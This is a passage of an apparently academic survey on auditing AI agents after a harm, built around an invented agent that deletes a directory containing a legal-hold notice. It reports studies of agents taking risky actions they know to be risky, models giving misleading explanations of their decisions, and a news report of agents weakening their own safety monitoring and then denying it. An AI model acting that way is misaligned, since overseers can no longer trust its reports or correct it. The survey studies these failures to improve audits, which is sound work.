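More recent evidence on instructions to ignore the outcome is less discouraging. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) includes a hindsight experiment with 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. Models first estimated the probability of each outcome without knowing what had happened. In separate sessions, they were told that one outcome had occurred and estimated how likely it had been. Some versions of the question instructed them to set the outcome aside and judge from the situation alone.

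The table shows how far the average estimate moved from true foresight, in percentage points. The last column combines two of Jhang's results.

| Model | Told to set the outcome aside | Not told to |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −2.3 | +46.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −3.2 | +0.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | −1.9 | +9.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | −4.0 | −3.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.0 | +49.6 |

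With the instruction, most of these models gave the outcome a slightly lower probability than they had when they didn't know it. The instruction made a very large difference for GPT-6.1 Sol and gpt-oss-120b. Without it, they may have thought the question was about what had happened rather than what could have been predicted.

Overcorrection, the reverse of ordinary hindsight bias, can also produce a wrong finding. Suppose that in a variant of the invented case, a blinded model would estimate a 7% chance of the loss, above the 5% threshold. If the auditor reveals the loss and the model overcorrects by three points, the estimate falls to 4%, and the auditor wrongly reports that the loss wasn't predictable. The auditor couldn't reliably fix this by adding three points to every estimate, because the error varies between models and even between reasoning settings of the same model.

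Jhang's results are compatible with Christian and Mazor's, partly because the two studies measured different things. Jhang averaged upward and downward shifts, which can cancel out, while Christian and Mazor measured distance from the right answer. A model that was 20 points too high on half of the situations and 20 points too low on the rest would have an average shift of zero but an average distance of 20. An auditor investigating one incident should care more about distance, because there are no other incidents to balance the error.

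Logits also magnify differences near certainty. A change from 99% to 99.99% is less than one percentage point but 4.6 logits. So the large numbers for GPT-4.1 may partly reflect answers that were already close to certain.

Jhang also tested newer models on common-sense predictions, while Christian and Mazor tested older ones on decisions involving race and gender. In Jhang's experiment, the outcome was a single statement that the model could identify and try to disregard. What a model learns about an incident in training is harder to isolate, which may be why Li and colleagues' instruction worked less well. Jhang notes that the situations came from a public dataset, so the models might have seen them before.

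The studies suggest that telling a recent model to ignore an outcome may work tolerably well on average, but they don't justify relying on that instruction in a particular case. If the outcome is in the model's context only because the auditor mentioned it, starting a new session without mentioning the outcome is easy and much safer.

### Remedies and their costs

The best protection is to use a reference model whose knowledge cutoff precedes the incident and to give it a record that omits the outcome. This keeps the outcome out of both the training data and the question. The best model deployed at the time of the harm will usually have an early enough cutoff, because its developer trained it before releasing it. That is another reason to prefer it to the best model available now.

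The main difficulty is getting access to a suitable older model. Developers withdraw or update old models, and an older model may be too weak to recognise a danger that a newer one would notice. A company that deploys agents could reduce this problem by storing a capable open-weight model at regular intervals for auditors to run later.

The auditor must also turn off web search, since a model trained before the incident could look it up. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on a forecasting system that searches the web, estimates that about 1.65% of the system's search results revealed later information, with no material effect on its scores. The risk would be greater in an audit, because a search for the company and the directory in the invented case might lead to a report of the loss.

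If no suitable older model exists, the next best choice is a fresh blinded copy of a newer one. The copy has no access to anything the auditor revealed in earlier conversations, but the auditor must prepare a clean record and do another run. The copy still retains whatever the model learned in training, though this may not matter if the incident never became public.

Masking names and dates offers weaker protection, but it can make a newer model less likely to connect the record with an incident it has read about. It can also remove information that the agent legitimately had. In the invented case, the ages of the snapshots help to show whether anyone still needed them. The auditor can shift all the dates by the same amount to preserve the intervals between them, but Jia's false-date results suggest that the new dates should avoid periods with well-known incidents of their own. The auditor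 should test the masked and unmasked versions separately and investigate any difference, which could come from leakage or from the loss of useful information.

Invented outcomes can reveal leakage, though they don't prevent it. Suppose the auditor in the invented case tells some fresh copies that the deletion destroyed vital records, tells others that nobody missed the files, and tells the rest nothing. The auditor also tells all of them to ignore anything they have heard about the outcome. If their average estimates of the loss are 7%, 1% and 2%, the six-point difference between the informed groups shows that the instruction isn't working. The estimate to use is the 2% from the uninformed copies, provided they didn't learn of the incident in training.

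A different control can test for knowledge from training. The auditor could take the invented record, replace HOLD.txt with signs that the payroll program still uses the directory, and leave the company's name and the date unchanged. A model that relies on the record should now warn about payroll. If it still warns about records under a legal order, the warning may come from training data about the incident. Any one warning could have another explanation, so the auditor would need several realistic variants, which take effort to write. Nobody has tested this control in an audit.

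### Leakage through editing

A blinded model can still receive clues about the outcome if the person who prepared the record knew it. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, measured this effect in tests of medical diagnosis. Developers of these tests often write the cases from hospital discharge summaries, which doctors complete after they know the diagnosis, and then filter out cases that name the diagnosis.

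Zhu and colleagues prepared different descriptions of the same 1,053 emergency patients. One used mainly information recorded when the patient arrived, such as the main complaint, vital signs and medical history. Another was a benchmark-style summary, and a third was the history from the discharge summary. Four models had to choose the correct diagnostic group from 50 options.

| Description of the patient | Average accuracy | With diagnosis terms deleted |
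|---|---|---|
| Information from arrival | 25.4% | 21.4% |
| Benchmark summary | 39.7% | 36.1% |
| Discharge history | 45.3% | 41.7% |

Deleting the diagnosis terms made all three descriptions harder but left the gaps between them almost unchanged. The remaining text included symptoms and abbreviations closely associated with the diagnosis, such as "melena", a sign of bleeding in the digestive tract. Zhu and colleagues also rewrote the arrival information as a narrative, which raised accuracy by only 1.5 points, so writing style wasn't the main cause of the gaps. The gaps appeared again in another 1,091 patients.

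These differences are an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. The hospital data contained no notes of what patients told doctors on arrival, so some of the extra details may have been known at that point. The doctor may have included others because he or she already knew which details mattered.

An auditor can make the same mistake without mentioning the outcome. Suppose the listing at step 14 of the invented case contains 400 files. If the auditor shortens it to the 10 that seem relevant, HOLD.txt becomes much easier to notice. A summary such as "the agent listed the directory but did not open HOLD.txt" is worse, because the agent's record would never single out one unopened file. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark on bias in news writing, lists a similar practice among the signs of hindsight bias: citing early warnings selectively while ignoring the uncertainty at the time.

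This kind of editing would make the agent look more careless than it was. Zhu and colleagues found that the benchmark summaries raised the scores of six diagnostic agents by an average of 7.2 points but barely changed their ranking. So in an audit that compares several reference models, their ranking might look reasonable even if the editing had helped all of them. Weaker models would pass the test for foreseeing the harm, and the auditor might conclude that the agent's peers would have avoided it.

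Giving the reference model the agent's exact input, as the protocol requires, keeps knowledge of the outcome out of the answer. If that input is too long for the model, someone who doesn't know the outcome should shorten it using a rule they also apply to the harmless cases, such as keeping every command and the first 50 lines of each result. If the rule removes HOLD.txt from the invented listing, the auditor needs a model that can read the full record, because restoring that line by hand would point the model to the answer.

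Masking can also create clues. When Zhu and colleagues replaced diagnosis terms in the summaries with a placeholder, a simple text classifier's accuracy rose from 49.1% to 52.5%, probably because the placeholder marked where a diagnosis had been. Deleting the terms didn't have this effect. In the invented record, a black bar over the company's name would be a clue if the harmless records had none. Deleting the name might break a file path or a command, so the auditor may need to substitute ordinary invented names in all the records.

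### Leakage through case selection

Auditors choose records because something went wrong, and a model may be able to detect that from the records themselves. A company might preserve every detail of an incident but keep only brief logs of routine work. The incident file might have "postmortem" in its name, or the record might end abruptly just before a deletion while records of harmless work run to completion. The auditor should give all the records neutral names, match their level of detail and cut each one just before a comparable action.

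The question can also reveal that there was an incident. For example, the sentence "You are assisting a forensic investigation" implies that harm occurred, even if the auditor never describes it. The protocol's open question about what could go wrong is more neutral.

As a final check, the auditor can ask a separate copy of the reference model to guess which records came from incidents and explain why. In the invented case, HOLD.txt would be a legitimate reason, because the agent had the same clue. If the model instead cited the unusually complete log, the auditor would have to prepare the records again. This check is also untested, and the model may not identify what really influenced its guess. A more convincing test would be to remove the suspected clue from all the records and see whether the guesses become less accurate.

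## Asking the agent what it foresaw or would have done

A reference model can show what some other model would have predicted. The auditor can also question the agent itself, much as an accident investigator interviews the driver. In the invented case, the auditor could ask three quite different things:

- "Is it risky to delete old files without checking whether anyone needs them?" A good answer would show that the agent's model has general knowledge of the risk, probably from training.
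- "Did you expect the deletion to destroy files that somebody needed?" A reliable yes would show actual foresight. A reliable no would still leave room for constructive knowledge.
- "Would you have deleted the directory if you had read the notice in HOLD.txt?" This is a counterfactual query. A reliable no would show that the missing fact mattered. A reliable yes would mean that opening the file would not have saved the records.

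All these questions, like those to a reference model, give the agent a cue it lacked when it acted. The one about the notice even names the file. A sensible answer therefore shows only what the agent's model can do with a hint.

The agent may also have no better access to its earlier reasoning than the auditor has. When the auditor adds a question to the end of the record, the model processes the whole record again to answer it. It could draw on the same internal computation that led to the deletion, or it could read the record as an outsider would and write a plausible explanation. The auditor can't tell which from the answer alone.

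### Knowing about a risk and acting on it

Models answer the general question about risk very well, but their answers are a poor guide to what they do. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, measured the difference. They used ToolEmu, a test environment in which a language model simulates the tools, so mistakes do no real damage. Agents worked on its 144 tasks and produced 934 records. A model picked out the records that contained risky actions, and the researchers kept 328 after removing near-duplicates and filtering by hand. They built three tests from each record:

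- In the knowledge test, a model reads a short abstract description and answers whether the action is risky. One example closely resembles the invented case: a user with a nearly full disk asks for help, and the agent deletes files without checking whether they are important.
- In the identification test, the model reads the record itself, including the commands and their results, and answers whether it is risky.
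- In the execution test, the model receives the record up to the point just before the risky action and continues the task. Another model scores the safety of what it does from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counts as a pass.

The nine models passed the knowledge test in more than 98% of cases, the identification test in 60–88% and the execution test in 5–26%. The table covers seven of them and has an extra column for execution tests in which the agent's instructions included safety guidelines.

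| Model | Knowledge | Identification | Execution | Execution with guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7% | 88.4% | 18.3% | 55.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 98.5% | 77.1% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4 | 99.4% | 60.4% | 18.6% | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 81.1% | 9.1% | 53.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.4% | 82.0% | 8.5% | 26.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 88.4% | 15.6% | 69.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 98.8% | 78.4% | 4.9% | 16.5% |

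The design of the tests probably exaggerates the gap. All 328 records are risky, so a model that called everything risky would get full marks on knowledge and identification. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, scored 85.1% on identification, far above GPT-4, but it may have been more inclined to answer yes. The execution test is stricter, and it uses only situations where an agent had already gone wrong, so agents would presumably pass more often on ordinary tasks. Some of the failures are also debatable. In one, a user asked Claude 3 Opus to delete every to-do item with "Test" in its title, and it deleted two without asking first. One was a reminder to study for a maths exam, but the user may have wanted that deleted too.

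Still, the guidelines raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate from 18% to 55% without including any facts about the particular task, so much of what the agents needed was already available to them. People who deploy agents may also have been careless if they left out such guidelines.

These models date from 2023 to early 2025. More recently, *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models. It took 157 records of accidental risks and varied features such as how many people an action affects, which gave 1,249 cases. Each model continued the record from a decision point by writing the next thought and action. Three other models then judged separately whether the thought recognised the risk and whether the action was safe.

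In some cases the agent could safely do what the user asked, and in others it had to question, change or refuse the request. The most capable models acted unsafely in 5–7% of the cases where they could safely comply and 27–40% of the others. The other general-purpose open-weight models did so in 12–22% and 58–83%, respectively. *AURA-Eval* doesn't test abstract knowledge and uses different cases, so its results don't show exactly how far the gap has narrowed.

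Agents most often acted unsafely when they hadn't recognised the risk at all in the preceding thought. Those that recognised it generally acted more safely, but not always. Even when Llama-3.1-8B had spelled out the likely consequences, about half of its actions were unsafe. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026), another safety benchmark, categorises such behaviour as "Aware but still executes". The ratings of recognition are rough, since Shang and colleagues found that even people agreed on them only 64% of the time.

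If an agent's model had general knowledge of a risk and the agent didn't apply it, that supports a finding that the agent should have known, just as a driver who knows the speed limit is careless if they never check the speedometer. But general knowledge doesn't amount to actual foresight, because an agent can know that unchecked deletions are risky without expecting a particular deletion to destroy something.

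However, nearly every model passes the knowledge test on nearly every risk, so a pass adds little to the case against a particular agent. A failure would be more informative, because it would suggest that the model had never learned about the danger. The identification test is more useful. If, in the invented case, a fresh copy of the agent's own model reads the record up to step 21 and warns that somebody may need the files, that would show that connecting the facts didn't require a stronger model. The auditor would still need to show the copy some harmless deletions to check that it doesn't warn about all of them too. Tang and colleagues did not include any.

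### What would have changed the decision

An agent that says it would have stopped after reading HOLD.txt is predicting its own behaviour. Researchers test such predictions with self-generated counterfactual explanations. A model makes a decision, then edits the input in a way it predicts will reverse that decision. The researchers then give the edited input to a fresh copy of the model to see whether the decision changes.

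Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, did this with seven models and three simple tasks. In one, a model decided whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, given its area and how many bedrooms, bathrooms and floors it had. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so the researchers could collect a model's decision on every input and find the smallest edit that would reverse each decision.

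When the researchers asked for any edit that would reverse the decision, the models usually succeeded but changed far more than necessary. OpenAI's o3 always succeeded, but on the house task it overshot by an average of 42% of the distance between the two most different houses. When it had to push a house above the threshold, it chose the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. When the researchers asked for the smallest edit that would reverse the decision, the models tended to change too little to reverse it. On a task about people's incomes, the average success rate fell from 97% to 36%. No model found the smallest possible edit more than 32% of the time on any task.

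Difficulty measuring distance doesn't explain the best models' failures, since o3 always picked the closest of four houses. In the 30 samples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning that the researchers read, the model treated the task as a puzzle about some other model and never tried to predict its own decisions. Explicitly telling it to predict itself raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

An auditor in the invented case could get either kind of bad answer. The agent might claim that it would have stopped if the operator had forbidden all deletions. That is probably true, but the auditor would learn nothing about HOLD.txt from it. The agent might instead claim that it would have stopped if the file had been called LEGAL_HOLD.txt, which is more informative but may well be false.

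Larger models do better on some tasks of this kind. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models, ranging from about 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. The models classified film reviews or judged the logical relation between two sentences, then edited the text to reverse their own answers. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Success may not require much self-knowledge, because a model that can write an unmistakably negative review will reverse almost any competent model's answer, including its own.

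Asking for the key evidence before the edit made the edits smaller and increased their overlap with the passages that people had marked as important, but the edits reversed the model's answer less often. An auditor who asks an agent for its reasons first could likewise get an account that sounds better but predicts the agent's behaviour less well.

A convincing explanation may also affect the auditor's confidence more than their accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 volunteers predict how GPT-4 would answer yes-or-no questions, based on its answer to a related question. When the volunteers also read GPT-4's explanation of that answer, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% and their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Some abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail. Explanations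 improved the accuracy of language models' predictions much more, by about 15 percentage points for a stronger model and 30 for a weaker one. An auditor could therefore let a model make the predictions, but should check them against what the agent does.

### Whether models know themselves better than outsiders do

There is more reason to question the agent about itself if it has privileged access, meaning information about itself that an observer couldn't get from its inputs and outputs. The best recent evidence in favour comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which shares its first author with the paper on decision boundaries. They asked 18 models to make decisions and explain them, for example on whether a patient had heart disease. Five other models then predicted each model's decisions on similar cases, with and without the explanation. The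 researchers measured the benefit of the explanation as

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for instance, the explanation has removed 30% of the errors. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the models' explanations removed between 11% and 37% of errors.

The researchers then replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had made the same decision. The models' own explanations were better in all five families they compared, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations removed 35.9% of the errors, and explanations from other families removed 31.7%, nearly 90% as many.

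In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues found no such advantage. They used CHIVE, an automated method that edits prompts to find what causes a model's unexpected behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on about 24,000 examples of how such edits had affected Qwen, then tested both on new edits. Qwen was no better than Llama at predicting Qwen's behaviour. When they repeated the experiment with examples of Llama's behaviour, Llama had no advantage either. In a separate test, models without this training explained their own odd behaviour, but their explanations didn't help other models predict what would change it.

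The results may conflict because the researchers studied different kinds of behaviour. The favourable results are about routine decisions based on a short list of facts. Karvonen and colleagues studied mistakes and surprises in real conversations, which are closer to what an auditor investigates, but they ran their direct test of privileged access only on small models.

A small advantage could also come from similarity alone. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the argument that models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and that every model is most similar to itself. If so, a closely related model might explain the deletion almost as well as the agent.

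Some self-reports only look like self-knowledge. A setting called temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model told to write a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting. Anyone who read the sentence could have made the same guess. An accurate self-report may also come from a fact the model learned about itself, rather than from observing how it made a decision. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises this possibility about models trained to report their own preferences.

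On this evidence, an auditor should give the agent's explanation about as much weight as a good outside model's explanation of the same record. Questioning the agent's own model about the risks is still useful, because its answers show what it can recognise, even if it has no insight into itself.

### How the answers go wrong

Agents may give reasons that had nothing to do with their decisions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it carried on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to carry on, saying that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, which would again kill the men. Across the models tested, 5–15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors were wrong about what the model would do in the next case. The main sign of this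 problem is a mismatch between the agent's stated reason and its conduct in a similar situation. If the agent in the invented case claimed that it only ever deletes files more than a year old, the auditor could check whether it had deleted newer ones earlier in the task.

An agent may also give the same answer whatever the truth is. Karvonen and colleagues gave models questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion about the right answer, and then asked whether their answer would change without it. The hint had changed the answer in exactly half of the cases. Qwen3-8B said yes at least 99% of the time, whether or not the hint had mattered. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B nearly always said no. Even when the hint had changed its answer, it said yes in only 19% of the multiple-choice questions and in none of the questions where the hint was the user's own opinion. An auditor who asked either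 model a single question could mistake its usual answer for evidence about whether the hint had mattered.

Agents sometimes falsely deny what they did. On October 20, 2026, OpenAI described an agent that had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then denied doing so, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The auditor should compare any denial with the commands in the action record, which are better evidence of what the agent did.

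Finally, the model that answers may not be the one that acted. Developers often update a model without changing the product's name, and a later version may have had extra training on how to treat files like HOLD.txt. A good answer from that version would not be evidence about the earlier one. Training a model to explain itself can cause the same problem because, as Karvonen and colleagues note, it may change the behaviour the model is supposed to explain. The auditor should record the exact version and settings. If in doubt, they can give the model several earlier steps from the record and see whether it chooses similar actions.

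### Rules for questioning

Nobody has tested the following rules together in an audit, but each of them addresses a problem that researchers have observed.

The auditor should question fresh copies of the same model version, giving each one exactly the input the agent had at the decision point, as with a blinded reference model. The auditor can then ask "What do you expect to happen if you go ahead?" instead of "What did you expect?", so the copy doesn't have to reconstruct an earlier state of mind. Each copy should receive the full input rather than a summary. In Kalyvas and colleagues' experiments, models tended to predict their own behaviour best when the original decision was still in the conversation. If the auditor also wants to question the agent in its original session, they should save a copy of the session first, since every question adds text that could influence the next answer.

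The auditor's question should not assume its answer. "Why did you ignore HOLD.txt?" implies that the agent noticed the file and chose to disregard it, and a cooperative model may invent a reason. The auditor can ask some copies of the agent whether the deletion is safe and others whether it is risky. If most copies in both groups say yes, they are probably just agreeing with the questioner.

As with a reference model, the auditor should also ask about decoy harms that did not occur. Counterfactual queries need controls too, which can be facts that should make no difference. Suppose that in the invented case, 18 of 20 fresh copies say they would keep the directory if it contained notice of a legal order. The auditor then asks another 20 whether they would keep it if somebody had created it on a Tuesday. If only 2 say yes, the copies are at least responding to the content of the fact. If 17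 say yes, the 18 answers about the legal order are very weak evidence that the notice would have made a difference.

Even answers that pass these checks are only leads to test, because models can behave differently when they have the means to act or when circumstances change. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) found that models that followed every rule in text-only tests could turn to high-risk actions once they had tools. When Shang and colleagues removed the chance to review an action before it took effect, 45 of 86 previously safe responses became unsafe. So if a copy in the invented case answers that it would have consulted the operator, the auditor should test whether it still does so when the operator is away.

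If the agent in the invented case claims it looked for a backup, the auditor can search the record for the command. If it admits it suspected a legal hold, the auditor should look for signs of that suspicion in its reasoning before step 22. Without such signs, the auditor shouldn't use the admission to change a finding of constructive knowledge to one of actual foresight or wilful blindness.

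## Re-running the agent with one fact changed

The auditor can re-run the agent instead of asking it what it would have done. They restore the agent at a recorded step, usually the decision point, and run it many times unchanged. The auditor then changes one fact, runs the agent the same number of times, and compares how often it takes the harmful action in each set of runs.

Watching an agent without changing anything can be misleading. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, tested two simulated agents in a T-shaped maze with a reward at the end of one arm. The floor was sand if the reward was on the left and grass if it was on the right. With the reward on the left, both agents went left with an estimated probability of 0.996. The researchers then varied the reward's position independently of the floor. When the reward was on the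 left, one agent still went left with probability 0.996, but the other went left with probability 0.536 because it had learned to follow the floor. Their simulator could rewind a run, change something and continue from there, as a re-run does with a language-model agent.

The auditor needs many runs because a language model's output is partly random, so the same input can lead to different actions. An agent that stops once after a change might have stopped anyway, so the auditor should compare the runs with the fact changed to re-runs with nothing changed, not to the original record.

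Developers already use similar methods to find out why agents fail at tasks. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a tool that resamples one step from the same model and measures how the outcomes change. The tool's developer validated it on synthetic cases with known causes. In one part of *ReplayRCA* (2026), a supervisor replaces an action just before an irreversible step, and replays measure the effect of the replacement.

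*CausalFlow* (2026) uses a looser standard and counts a step as responsible for a failure if at least one replacement leads to success. That would be too loose for an audit, because a rerun with no changes may also succeed sometimes. The model that writes the replacements also receives feedback about the failure, so its suggestions benefit from hindsight. None of these methods tests whether a harm was foreseeable.

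### The invented case in 120 runs

In the invented case, the deletion destroyed HOLD.txt along with everything else. The auditor therefore gets the text of the notice from the legal department and rebuilds the directory on a test server, using the listing from step 14 and dummy files with the same names. The auditor then runs the agent 30 times under each of four conditions, starting each run from step 21. The intervals in the table are 95% Wilson intervals, as in the reference-model test.

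| Change at step 21 (invented) | Runs that delete the directory | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 of 30 | 63–90% |
| Text of HOLD.txt inserted | 2 of 30 | 2–21% |
| Neutral text of the same length inserted | 23 of 30 | 59–88% |
| Agent asked what could go wrong | 8 of 30 | 14–44% |

The 24 deletions in the unchanged runs show that the agent usually deleted the directory. The auditor should also read the six invented runs that didn't end in deletion. If the agent opened HOLD.txt in some of them, the same model could find a reason to check the file from the same input without a hint. That would be strong evidence that it should have checked the first time.

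Inserting the text of the notice cuts the deletions from 24 to 2. The invented agent would almost always have kept the records if it had read the file, so not reading the file explains the loss. But this doesn't show that it should have read the file. The result could have been the same if the notice had been in a locked filing cabinet that the agent couldn't open, so the auditor still needs the information check.

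The neutral text tests whether the agent stopped merely because something interrupted it or made its input longer. That probably wasn't the reason, since the agent still made the deletion in 23 of the 30 runs with the neutral text. Thirty runs can't rule out a moderate effect, because the neutral text's true effect on the deletion rate could be anything from a rise of 17 percentage points to a fall of 24. But the deletion rate was 70 points lower with the notice than with the neutral text (interval 47 to 83), and a moderate effect of the interruption couldn't explain a difference that large.

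The last condition is the most useful for assessing constructive knowledge. The question gives the invented agent no new facts about the directory, yet deletions fall to 8. The agent apparently had enough information to hesitate but didn't consider the risk until somebody asked. However, the question might make it hesitate before any deletion. If deletions fall as sharply in the matched harmless cases, the result is weak evidence that HOLD.txt was a warning. The auditor should also count the answers that mention the loss of files somebody needed.

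Agents with other faults would produce different results. The next table compares the agent in the invented case with two more invented agents.

| Change at step 21 (invented) | Audited agent | Indifferent agent | Agent that can't connect the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Text of HOLD.txt inserted | 2 | 23 | 3 |
| Neutral text inserted | 23 | 24 | 23 |
| Asked what could go wrong | 8 | 22 | 22 |

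The indifferent agent deletes the directory no matter what it learns. Opening the file wouldn't have saved the records, so lack of foresight didn't cause the loss. An agent that misunderstood the notice could produce the same numbers, so the auditor should ask separate copies of the agent what the notice requires. The third agent keeps the directory when it reads the notice but can't work out the danger from the file name, even when asked. That is weaker evidence of carelessness, though the agent might still be at fault under an objective standard.

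An agent that wanted to destroy the records would also ignore the notice. To tell it from an indifferent one, the auditor could add the fact that a complete backup exists. The indifferent agent would have no reason to change its behaviour, but the destructive one might lose interest in the directory or go looking for the backup.

### Automated experiments on prompts

The CHIVE method of Karvonen and colleagues automates this kind of experiment for a model's individual responses. It has four steps:

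1. Sample: the model under study answers tens of thousands of prompts, usually 30 times each.
2. Screen: an investigator model, typically Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour and writes a yes-or-no question for detecting it.
3. Investigate: the investigator runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each, it edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
4. Verify: an independent judge scores how well the experiments support the explanation.

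In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function adds the second number to a random number below the first, so randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses, claiming in one that the values ran from 2 to 9. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30 responses. Other names that suggested a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also triggered the error. Gemma had relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

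An investigation costs about $1 to $2 in fees for the investigator model, excluding the cost of running the model under study. Re-running an agent would probably cost more, because each run must process a long record and may continue for many steps. CHIVE's main experiments used responses of up to 500 tokens, and only about 9% of the prompts in its usual collection came from agent-style tasks.

Two of its practices would suit an audit. The yes-or-no question stays the same throughout an investigation, so nobody can redefine the behaviour after seeing the results. The model that describes each edit for the final dataset isn't shown the edit's effect, so its descriptions can't reveal the answer.

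Karvonen and colleagues also used these experiments to test whether reading a model's internal activity helps predict its behaviour. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. In some versions, Claude could also use one of three tools. Activation oracles answer questions about the model's internal activity, natural-language autoencoders describe that activity in words, and sparse autoencoders break it down into labelled features.

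None of the tools improved the predictions. The researchers measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one. In all the settings tested on Gemma, the tools changed AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every uncertainty interval included zero. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions stated a causal link for only 0.6% of the claims in which the edit changed the behaviour. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests on models trained to have a hidden quirk. They may still be useful for questions that can't be tested with an edit, but an auditor who can re-run the agent should do that first.

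Training models to predict the effects of edits on their own behaviour worked better. Both trained Qwen models improved substantially on new investigations, including some with prompts from a different source, and came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8, which had only the transcript. The researchers also trained them to write open explanations. These helped weaker models predict the behaviour but misled stronger ones, because they made confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

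Karvonen and colleagues point out that nobody needs a prediction if they can run the experiment. But predictions could help an auditor choose which facts to test when a record contains hundreds. Thinking of possible causes may be fairly easy. When the researchers described four odd behaviours to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, the models' first three guesses included the cause that earlier research had identified at least 60% of the time.

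### Questioning a program with a solver

Other researchers have developed stricter versions of this idea for programs that they can analyse mathematically. Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023), in *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, treat a self-driving car's program somewhat like a witness under cross-examination. The investigator chooses a moment from the car's logs and can ask three kinds of question:

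- A factual question is whether the program did something.
- A "might" question is whether it would have done something in at least one of a range of situations.
- A "would" question is whether it would have done it in all of them.

The tool converts the program's possible paths into a logical formula, and an automated solver uses it to prove an answer for the entire range. If a single situation settles the question, the solver also gives it as an example.

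In the test case, a car without the right of way enters an intersection because another car is signalling a right turn. The other car goes straight, and the two collide. The researchers trained three versions of the first car's decision model. The standard car was rewarded for speed but heavily penalized for crashing, the impatient car was rewarded only for speed, and the "pathological" car was rewarded mostly for crashing.

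All three cars drove into the intersection, so the factual question didn't distinguish them. The researchers then asked whether each car might have stayed put if the other car's signal had been different. The answer was yes for the standard car and no for the other two. When the researchers also varied the other car's position, they found that the pathological car might have waited but the impatient car never would have. Each question about the signal took the solver about 8 seconds, and each one that also included position took two to five minutes.

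Re-runs can show that an agent might have acted differently, but they can't prove that it would have. One unchanged run that spares the directory is enough to show that the invented agent might have spared it. The 28 runs in which it spared the directory after reading the notice don't prove that it always would, and the other two prove that it wouldn't always do so.

The solver method doesn't carry over directly to language-model agents. It requires the program's code and assumes that the program is deterministic, while agents usually choose their words partly at random. An auditor could turn the randomness off, but the solver would still have to analyze a calculation involving billions of parameters. The range of situations is also harder to specify, because nobody can define "every notice that HOLD.txt might have contained" as neatly as a car's position, which is a number between two limits.

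### The intention quotient

Cano Córdoba (2025), a co-author of the solver study, proposes a way to measure how far an agent acted as if it were aiming at a harm. The method, in the doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI*, compares the agent with the best and worst possible agents in the same situation. Let P_max be the highest probability of the harm that any permitted way of acting could produce, P_min the lowest, and P_agent the probability given how this agent acts. Then

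agency = P_max − P_min

intention quotient = (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

Agency measures how much the agent's choices could affect the outcome. An intention quotient near 1 means the agent acted almost as if it wanted the harm, and one near 0 means it did almost everything it could to avoid it. If agency is low, the quotient is weak evidence either way. To cover several moments, the method averages their quotients, weighted by agency.

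In the thesis's example, a car hits a pedestrian on a crosswalk when the road is slippery and a parked truck blocks the view. Cano Córdoba drew a conclusion only when the average agency was at least 0.5. He then treated a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intent and a quotient of 0.25 or less as evidence against it. In the recorded events, the quotient was 0.73 and the agency was only 0.18, because the car could do little on a slippery road.

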